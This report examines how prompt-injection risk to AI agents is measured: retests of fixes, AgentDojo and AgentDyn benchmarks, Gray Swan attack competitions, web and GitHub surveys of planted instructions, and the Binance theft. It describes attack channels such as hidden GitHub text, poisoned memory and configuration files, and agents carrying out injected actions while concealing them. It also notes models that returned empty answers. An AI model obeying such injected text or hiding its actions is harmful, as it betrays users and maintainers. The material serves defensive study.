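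To learn whether a weakness survives a fix, testers have to try to get around the fix. Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks well, and the strongest of them worked only 11% of the time in one set of CAISI's tests. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model and reached an 81% success rate on held-out tasks. Rerunning only the old attacks would have made the problem look nearly solved. The model is old, but this lesson about testing still applies.

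Text-based fixes are especially easy for agents to miss. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested repairs to skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. Attacks worked in 13 of 30 combinations of model and skill before the repairs and in three afterwards. In one of the three, the repaired skill instructed the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model didn't follow that instruction. In the other two, the new warning was in a troubleshooting section that the agents apparently never read before taking the harmful action.

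A fix in the harness can be more reliable but still stop only some attacks. In GitInject, a setting that stops GitHub from leaving a credential in the agent's working folder blocked three of nine attacks, and the agent still completed all five legitimate tasks. The only single measure that stopped all nine was limiting automatic reviews to people on a trusted list, which defeats much of the purpose for a project that wants help from strangers. Removing the type of configuration file used in the attacks also helped, but vendors keep adding new types, and GitInject did not test those.

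### How much to publish

A comparison by Fang and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much withheld details matter. For five jailbreaks, they compared versions built from the original paper alone with versions built from the paper and its code. Average success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one complicated attack the code added nearly 49 percentage points. A tester without the code could easily conclude that the reported success rate was exaggerated.

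The same figures apply to criminals. Withholding the code would lower an attacker's success rate by about 20 points on average, but the attacks would still work most of the time. It wouldn't delay attackers much either, since Fang's system took an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack. Keeping an attack's exact wording secret also protects little, because ten other wordings worked in the GitInject rewording test.

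Noma was almost completely open, publishing both the malicious issue and the record of the live run. Anyone can see what the agent read and did, which is far more convincing than a description. Isbarov and colleagues also defend publication. They argue that the workflows are already public, the weakness isn't obscure, and many of the fixes take little effort, so withholding the details would mostly keep project maintainers from learning about the problem.

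The argument for publishing working attacks is strongest where a vendor can fix the product for everyone at once. With GitHub workflows, each project has its own copy of the file and must fix it separately. Some maintainers will never hear of the problem, and a public tool with working attacks makes their projects easier to find and exploit. Keeping the tool private wouldn't fix those projects, but fewer people might be able to attack them.

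Researchers usually compromise by delaying the release of their attacks. Isbarov and colleagues gave GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full details and proposed fixes, waited for the agreed disclosure period to pass, and then released the attack texts with their software, GitInject. But the vendors could change their products in the meantime, so a tester who downloads GitInject today may find that an attack no longer works and be unable to tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the original paper was wrong.

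A researcher can also publish everything except the attack text. The other details of a good report, and an account of what blocked the failed attempts, would let most customers judge whether they are exposed, though they would still have to trust the researcher about the attack itself.

A trusted third party can supply some of that trust. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that CAISI will receive data from a public contest run by Gray Swan, including the attack strategies participants submitted. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own measurements, but a similar organization could also rerun attacks from individual disclosures and publish only the success rates and configurations. It would have to rerun them while the vulnerable version was still running, or persuade the vendor to keep a copy. Otherwise it could check only the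 researcher's logs.

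## Benchmarks and public attack competitions

Rerunning a disclosed attack tests one claim about one product. Benchmarks and public attack competitions cover many systems and count failed attacks as well as successful ones, so they give the total number of attempts, which most informal reports leave out. But readers can easily mistake the resulting success rates for the chance that an attack on a real product will work.

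### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for prompt injection. It simulates four environments: an office suite with mail and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. They contain made-up data and 74 tools that an agent can use to read or change it.

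Every security case combines a user's request with an attacker's goal. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. The software puts the attacker's instruction in data the agent will read during the task. When the agent finishes, an ordinary program compares the bank's records from before and after the task. It checks separately whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

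AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment produces 629 cases, 240 of them from the office suite's 40 tasks and 6 goals. An agent vulnerable to one of those six goals could fail all 40 cases that use it, so the 629 cases are less informative than 629 unrelated attacks would be. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs, so AgentDojo scores from different years may not cover the same cases.

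AgentDojo has three main metrics: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack, and the attack success rate. The first two are necessary because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score.

In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases. Adding an attack detector lowered the rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The tested models are now obsolete, so these scores are out of date.

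### Scores in late 2026

A much newer comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November with its first model, Beam. Reflection's staff adapted AgentDojo to their own harness and ran 949 attacks on each of eleven models. They then repeated the test with a short policy in the harness's prompt, which instructs the agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. These are some of the results:

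| Model | Attack success rate | With the policy | User tasks completed, no attack or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 60.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 83.5% |

Nemotron's rate is low partly because it failed to complete many tasks of any kind. A few sentences in the harness cut Inkling's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%, so a score may reveal little about the model alone. Because Reflection used its own harness, none of these figures is directly comparable with published AgentDojo scores.

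The comparison doesn't include the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already score so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests can hardly measure further progress.

These results do not show that prompt injection is nearly solved. Reflection used AgentDojo's default attack, a single fixed message that poses as the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. Debenedetti's team used an attack of this kind in 2024, so developers have had two years to train their models against it. Kimi K3 did not fail in any of the 949 cases, which is good evidence that it resists this message but much weaker evidence that it would resist a new one.

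The same report describes how Gray Swan, the security company that runs the largest public attack competitions, tested Beam with a more persistent attacker called Shade. Shade automatically writes new injections and gets up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, which makes comparisons between models unreliable but hardly weakens the finding that Beam could be successfully attacked.

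Debenedetti and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks aimed at a particular defence. Testers who run only the default attack, as Reflection did in this comparison, get a repeatable result with little effort but lose most of the benefit of that design.

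### What the simulations leave out

AgentDojo's bank is a small program with invented records, and most other benchmarks use similar simulations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classes 34 of 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, four as running real tools in isolated containers, and only one as using live systems. Of the 40, 24 measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent could score well on them by refusing nearly everything.

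Simulation can hide failures. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark called RAS-Eval, whose developers found 32 ways for agents to fail with real tools but only 16 with simulated ones. Similarly, in the GitInject comparison, existing simulators missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub.

The test harness also usually lacks the product's defences. A benchmark of the model behind Copilot, for example, would have included none of the defences that Aim's researchers had to get past in EchoLeak. A well-built product may therefore be fairly safe even if its model scores poorly, and a product that lets anyone's text change its permission settings may be unsafe despite its model's excellent score.

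#### Tasks that are too easy to defend

Usefulness scores can also make a defence look better than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDojo's documents also contain few helpful instructions, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, so a filter that removes every instruction barely lowers the usefulness score.

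AgentDyn has 60 tasks, each involving replanning and at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. The researchers tested nine defences on an agent running GPT-4o. Some had kept successful attacks near zero on AgentDojo while barely reducing the agent's usefulness, but none performed acceptably on the new tasks. Two filters mistook helpful instructions for malicious ones so often that the agent completed almost nothing.

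GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer ones depend less on the policy. In Reflection's version of AgentDyn, attacks on Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked at most 0.2% of the time without the policy, and each model completed over 80% of the tasks when nobody attacked. Other models did much better on one benchmark than the other. Attacks on Muse Glimmer worked 3% of the time in the AgentDojo version, compared with 17% in the AgentDyn version. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rates were 18% in the AgentDojo version and 10% in the AgentDyn version.

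### Which attacks have benchmarks

In their survey, Shahriar and colleagues counted how many of 25 benchmark papers tested each entry point. Fourteen papers tested tool responses and nine tested user queries. Only one tested an agent's persistent memory, and none tested messages between agents. Research on attacks has a similar imbalance, which they suggest arises because a researcher can test a user query without setting up tools, memory or a second agent.

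Case reports such as Rehberger's already describe attacks that persist in an agent's memory, but AgentDojo can't detect these because each of its cases takes place within a single session. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares the difference between single-session and persistent attacks to the difference between reflected and stored cross-site scripting. In the reflected form, a malicious script runs when somebody opens a particular link, while in the stored form, the website saves the script and serves it to later visitors. Poisoned memory resembles the stored form because it can affect every later session that loads it.

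*MemSecBench* (2026) starts to fill this gap with a benchmark that tracks malicious content from when an agent saves it to memory during an ordinary task until it later causes harm. The benchmark also tests whether the memory can be repaired afterwards. For flaws in less-tested parts of an agent, a careful blog post may still be the best evidence available, even though it doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

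### Why published rates run from 24% to 98%

Siddik's *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) collects reported success rates for prompt injection and memory poisoning that range from about 24% to 98%. The lowest rate is from InjecAgent, a benchmark that tested an agent running GPT-4 on 1,054 cases. The highest is from GhostWriter, an attack on an agent's memory.

GhostWriter's 98% is the rate at which the malicious text got into the agent's memory. The text took effect in 60% of cases. Another memory attack, MINJA, had rates of 95% and 70% for the same two stages. Counting only attacks that produced the intended action narrows the range to 24% to 70%. Siddik attributes the overall spread to differences in the agents, the attack surface and whether defences were on.

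*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) proposes separating three levels of attack success: changing what the model writes, changing the agent's goal or chosen action, and causing a verifiable unauthorised change in the outside system. Success rates can differ widely between these levels. In tests of web agents with the WASP benchmark, injections started to divert agents in up to 85.7% of cases, but the attacker's whole task succeeded in only 16.7%. WASP's developers called this "security by incompetence", since the agents were often not capable enough to finish the task. A more capable agent could therefore be riskier even if it were no easier to divert, because it could complete the attacker's task more often.

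Two studies can report the same rate for different events. Shahriar and colleagues found two papers that each report an average attack success rate of 84.30%, one for attacks on 13 models and the other for hijacked actions in three kinds of application.

Rankings of models aren't much steadier. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the result was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Only two of the benchmarks were about prompt injection. The others tested whether models obey harmful requests or break rules to reach a target, so the result doesn't show that injection benchmarks rank models differently. But because the four rankings agreed so little, a buyer shouldn't rely on a general "agent safety" ranking to choose a model for reading mail.

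### The 2025 competition

Competitions fall between benchmarks and informal red-teaming reports as evidence. As in a benchmark, the organisers choose the targets, define success and record the failures. But the attackers are people who can see how an agent responds and change their approach, as Rehberger did. CAISI values competitions for this reason, particularly for testing models that already withstand well-known fixed attacks.

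The largest competition with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan organised it, and the UK AI Security Institute was a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. They typed some attacks directly to the agent and hid others in data. An automated judge ruled on each attack first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded.

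Gray Swan (2025) kept the models' identities secret during the contest. This reduces selection bias, because participants couldn't all target the most famous model, as researchers apparently did with OpenClaw. Effort could still differ between models. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, for example, and acknowledge that this may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because participants had already perfected attacks on other models.

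#### From 3% to nearly 100%

The organisers' own summaries of these data sound contradictory. The abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports attack success rates near 100%. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by one of Gray Swan's researchers, gives both a 100% success rate and one violation every 25 chats, which is 4%. All of the following figures come from the same competition:

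| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts | 3.4% |
| Average rate across categories of violation | 12.7% |
| The same average, hidden instructions only | 27.1% |
| Scenarios in which one selected attack worked | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Scenarios in which at least one of 10 to 100 selected attacks worked | nearly 100% for most models |

The 3.4% figure includes every clumsy first attempt. The 12.7% figure is probably higher because it is an average of rates, so a scenario with few attempts can count as much as one with many.

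For the last two rows, the researchers picked only attacks that had already succeeded, 4,700 in all, and ran them against 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the competition. They also counted scenarios instead of attempts, and treated a scenario as broken if any attack worked. A model that resists 97 of 100 attacks in every scenario has an attack success rate of 3% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by scenario.

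The 3.4% figure describes a typical attempt by a typical participant, while the figure near 100% describes an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks and can keep trying. Quoting only one figure will make the same agents look either fairly safe or hopelessly insecure.

### The 2026 competition paper

In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which reports the results of a second competition, this one only about indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, office-type tools and control of a computer screen.

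An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about an urgent contract as read, and its final reply gave the user no hint of this. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2%. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Dividing the same successes by submissions would have given a rate of 12.8%, four times as high. Dziemian and colleagues used all attempts, which is the better choice for readers who want to know how often attacks fail.

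Every model was successfully attacked at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios included in the main results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

#### Can the ranking be trusted?

The organisers gave each model a random pseudonym for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by pseudonym, so which model came first was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate.

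Effort was still uneven across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. More attempts don't necessarily raise a model's attack success rate, but a model that happens to attract one very skilled attacker could look worse than it is.

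Sponsorship is another reason for some caution. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its three models had some of the lowest attack success rates. But the pseudonyms and the automated checks of the agents' actions left little room for favouritism, and Anthropic's rivals also helped design the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL. The sample was skewed because it included more attacks on the models that had failed more often. But the 44 attacks that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. This asymmetry is better evidence of a real difference in resistance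 than the competition rates alone.

The reruns also showed that many attacks didn't work twice on the same model. The organisers had judged each attack only once because there were so many, so some of the 8,648 successes were partly luck, and some of the failures might have succeeded on a second try.

### How far the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their results are an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn and don't measure how often attacks happen in the real world. Participants knew exactly which action to trigger, and before writing an injection they could read the whole conversation and see which tools the agent had already used. A criminal writing to a stranger's mail agent would have to guess most of this. The organisers also disabled extended reasoning on most models and asked companies to turn off the filters and other guardrails that normally run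 alongside them.

These are good reasons to think that a typical attempt on a finished product would fail more often. But "upper bound" is too strong if taken to cover every attacker. The rates are averages over experts and beginners, so an expert could do considerably better than 0.5%. Each participant also had only one message to influence the agent, whereas a real attacker might build up to the harmful request over several.

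The secrecy requirement also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on its reply, so its published rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times its published rate. If an agent sends a user's password to a stranger, telling the user may help, but the password has still been exposed.

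### What 0.5% means over many tries

An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts on an agent, each with a 0.5% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 59% chance.

The competition data show that this calculation can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, and participants had spread their efforts evenly, they should have broken about 30 of the scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. An agent might survive far more than 200 attempts in a hard scenario and fail within the first 20 in an easy one.

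Attempts are also related because attackers reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research that found a similar problem in companies' own testing, where a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Training on more of these attacks left agents easier to hijack.

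Real attackers also learn from failures, which makes their later attempts more likely to work, though defenders may reduce those odds by blocking a sender or changing a setting.

Correlation matters even more when one attacker targets many customers of the same product. If an attacker sends an email to 200 companies and the average success rate is again 0.5%, independent outcomes would mean a 63% chance that at least one company is harmed. If the email instead works on either every copy of the product or none, there is a 0.5% chance that all 200 are harmed. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but an insurer would view the second very differently because all 200 losses would occur together.

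### Later rounds and production harnesses

Gray Swan has kept running the indirect injection contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Regular rounds with new scenarios and current models keep the contest from becoming outdated, as fixed benchmarks do. They also make trends harder to interpret, since a lower attack success rate in August than in April could come from better models, harder scenarios or weaker attackers.

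The mix of competitors may well change. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform, partly to attract people of all backgrounds to red-teaming. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. If thousands of beginners join, the success rate per attempt could fall even if no model improves.

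In late 2026 Gray Swan also started a three-week contest called IPI Black, which may be the same as the $300,000 challenge. Participants look for indirect injections that work against the production harnesses real customers use. Reflection, which is co-sponsoring the contest and entered Beam in it, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date. Reflection's November report gives no results from the contest.

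A contest of this kind could combine the main strengths of both sorts of evidence. A successful attack would reveal a flaw in a product people use, as Rehberger's posts did, and the organisers would also know how many attempts had failed. For the results to be useful to customers, the organisers would need to publish the attempts for each product, the permissions each agent had, and whether the vendor's normal safeguards were on. Even then, the number of attempts would depend on the prize money and the rules, so a company would need other evidence to learn how many criminals are attempting such attacks.

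## Attacks and losses observed in use

Competition organisers invite and pay people to attack agents, so their counts don't measure how many people would do so uninvited. One research team searched text on the open web for uninvited attempts, and another searched GitHub. Both found thousands of instructions written for AI systems, but very few were attempts to steal anything.

### Injections on the open web

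Khodayari and colleagues published the web study in April 2026. They confirmed 12,075 injections in pages that Common Crawl had collected in October 2025. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers and devices, bringing the total to 15,387.

The larger total is useful for studying what injections look like, but it can't be divided by the 1.2 billion addresses to get a rate. The researchers found the extra cases by searching Censys and Shodan for pages with suspicious phrases, so nobody knows how many ordinary pages they came from. The Common Crawl data alone give a rate of about 10 injections per million addresses.

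Site operators had put 78% of the injections on their own sites, and many apparently wanted to keep bots away or spoil the data they collected. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system or corrupting its output | 8,894 |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 |
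| Changing the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Nearly all of the first group were meant to make a model produce junk, such as random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, but an owner who feeds nonsense to an unwanted scraper may well see it as self-defence. The 157 attempts to make an agent run a command are more worrying, and some of those commands were destructive. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the system's hidden prompt and four targeted secrets.

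Most of these injections look more like standing notices than attacks on a particular victim. About half were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

Rehberger and Aim worried instead about a stranger planting text somewhere the victim trusts. The closest match in the web study is text that users posted on other people's sites, such as forum comments. The study found 220 such injections on 127 pages in Common Crawl, about one page in 9 million, and not all of them were malicious.

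#### How often models obeyed

Across all 5,200 summarising trials, models followed the injection 81 times, or 1.6%, with compliance peaking at 8%. The 13 models as a group followed it most often when they received the page as plain text, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% when they received its HTML code. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers, so the model is more likely to treat it as part of the article.

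Some of the low rates make the models look more resistant than they are. With the longest format, about 26% of trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, and failing to produce a summary is not evidence that a model resisted the injection. In six trials, the model warned about the injection and then followed it.

Obeying usually did little harm in this experiment, because the models had no tools and could only write a strange summary.

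### Attacks on GitHub

GitHub is a more promising place to look for serious attacks because many projects there run agents that read whatever strangers submit, and some of those agents hold credentials. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware searched about 143 million public issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026.

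Researchers looked for text that GitHub hides from people but passes on to agents. Software found hidden text in 4.9 million items, and language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI system. In 60% of those, GitHub had copied the text from the project's own template for new issues or pull requests. People then reviewed the remaining 5,251 one by one and confirmed 2,281 findings, or 16 per million items searched.

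Only 43 of the 2,281 findings were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, such as a marker showing other agents that somebody had already claimed a task. Most of the rest either restricted what agents could do or adjusted what they wrote. Dozens of these were instructions for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese.

#### Why people had to check

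Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injections. After they removed text from project owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. The largest group of false alarms, 53, was ordinary English that happened to match a phrase. Another 29 were security reports or discussions, and 12 were tests of filters and detectors. Nakibly and Babo summarise the false alarms as people discussing, quoting or testing prompt injection, which doesn't quite match this breakdown.

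Language models were not much better at recognising attacks. A model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks before the final review. People agreed on 32 of them and found 11 more attacks that the model had put in a milder category. A company that published the model's count without checking it would have reported about 24 times as many attacks as people found.

#### Who attacked whom

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project's maintainers ran themselves, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's configuration first. The goal was to steal credentials in 19 cases, to get the agent to do a job for the attacker in 16, and to forge the agent's verdict in eight, for example by making it pass an issue that it should have held back.

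The count of 43 slightly overstates how many people were doing this. One account posted the same bait in 11 of its own projects to get any agent that worked on the issue to promote the account. Without those 11, the monthly totals from June to September 2026 were 4, 5, 8 and 4, with no clear trend.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several targeted projects with public bug bounties. The typical attacker's account was nearly three years old. Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled, harmless tests, but kept these six because the services can receive real secrets and a victim couldn't tell whether the attack was a test. That choice is sensible for measuring what agents are exposed to, but it means the 43 attacks may include informal red-teaming and can't be treated as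 a count of criminals.

#### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the attacks could work by giving all 43 to five models in a simulated setting. Each model had four pretend tools and one chance to respond. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out eight of the attacks (19%) at least in part. The other four models carried out none. Luna also carried out none when the researchers removed the hidden text, which confirms that the text was responsible.

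These numbers are too small to give precise rates. If the attacks were independent, eight successes in 43 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 33%, and none in 43 with a rate as high as 7%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 11 copies of the bait were not independent attacks.

Luna's failures were also concentrated. It obeyed seven of the 17 attacks on agents that sort issues, or 41%, and none of the 16 meant to make it do a side job. The failures on issue sorting matter because a project has good reason to use a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

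Two of the models that resisted the hidden text often did so by giving no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 returned nothing in 22 of its 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. A few of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, so it may not have caused all of them. Such refusals might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a project's agent from working.

### A rough estimate of exposure

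Suppose an agent reads 10,000 random GitHub items a year. Its chance of meeting at least one attack is about

10,000 × 43 ÷ 142.7 million ≈ 0.3%

If it obeys 19% of attacks, as Luna did, its chance of being hijacked is about

0.3% × 19% ≈ 0.06%

At that rate, a single agent would be hijacked about once every 1,800 years. If 100,000 agents each read that many items, there would be about 56 hijackings a year, so a risk that is negligible for one project could still matter to GitHub. For each of the other four models, the best single estimate is zero, though 43 trials are too few to rule out a small risk.

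A similar calculation for the web depends almost entirely on what counts as an attack. An agent that reads 10,000 random pages has about an 8% chance of encountering an injection of any kind, but at most about a 0.008% chance of encountering one of the attempts at data theft. Real browsing isn't random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, where people and their agents probably spend much of their time.

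#### Why the average misleads prominent projects

Attackers on GitHub favoured certain organisations. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on projects belonging to six organisations: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and the software company Elastic. These organisations were early to let agents sort and review contributions in public.

Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line, was attacked four times between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in order, and the first and last attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. That is roughly one attack for every 2,000 new issues and pull requests, more than a thousand times the average rate. Choosing the most frequently attacked project after seeing the data exaggerates the difference, but chance can't plausibly explain one that large.

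If each of those four attacks had an independent 19% chance of success, at least one would succeed 56% of the time. Google's agent may use a different model and have other protections, so this is not an estimate for that agent, and the study does not show that any of the four attacks worked. But a maintainer of a famous project who relied on the 0.06% figure could underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly a thousand.

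An obscure project whose agent reads only what its owner writes probably faces much less risk than average, although a few personal projects with hardly any followers were attacked too. In one case, the owner of a small game bot let a coding agent carry out users' requests, and one request contained a hidden backdoor.

Agents can also encounter an attack long after it is posted. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent installed next year and set to work on old issues could still read it.

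### What the searches miss

Both studies give lower bounds on the number of injections, and the methods they miss include some of those that worked best for researchers.

The GitHub search covered only hidden text. Aonan Guan put some of his instructions in pull request titles, which anyone can see, so the search would have missed those even if criminals had copied them widely. The search also left out code and configuration files, although configuration files were the more effective channel in the GitInject tests.

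Their coverage of comments was also thin. They had a complete record of new issues and pull requests for four months, but for comments they relied on a public archive that in August 2026 held only about 2% of GitHub's new issues. They found no attacks in comments, but this is much weaker evidence of their absence than finding none in a complete record.

Khodayari and colleagues' list of phrases was mostly in English, so they could have missed instructions in other languages. They could also have missed instructions inside images or behind a login. A site can also show an injection only to visitors that appear to be AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. An attacker who made that effort would probably be more dangerous than the typical site owner in the study.

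Neither team could look inside private mailboxes, company chats or shared documents. EchoLeak worked through email, and nobody has published a comparable count of injections in email. The rate could be very different there, because it depends on what people stand to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of résumés, about 600 times the rate of AI-directed hidden text on GitHub. Job applicants know that software may read their résumés, and they have an obvious reason to try to influence that software.

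The results also reflect only one point in time. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the analysis gave no overall rate, so the increase could be from a very low base. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

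GitHub projects may be helping attackers by leaving hidden notes for their own agents. The rate at which projects left these notes rose fivefold between June and September 2026, and 47 of the notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same note. Nakibly and Babo found no attacker who had copied one, and they didn't test whether the agents check who wrote a note before acting on it.

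### The Binance theft

Most companies care more about losses than about attempted attacks. The largest loss so far with any connection to a company's own AI tools came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Binance published its findings five days later. *Binance*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes an attack that began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

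In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, he downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and began emptying the wallets. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the money had been frozen or intercepted.

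The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

#### How much did AI matter?

People who disagree about the role of AI in the theft are often talking about different AI systems. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, meant the attackers' AI when he told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). The day before Binance released its findings, Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believed North Korean hackers used AI to research targets and deceive people. That may be true of the group in general, but it isn't evidence about this theft.

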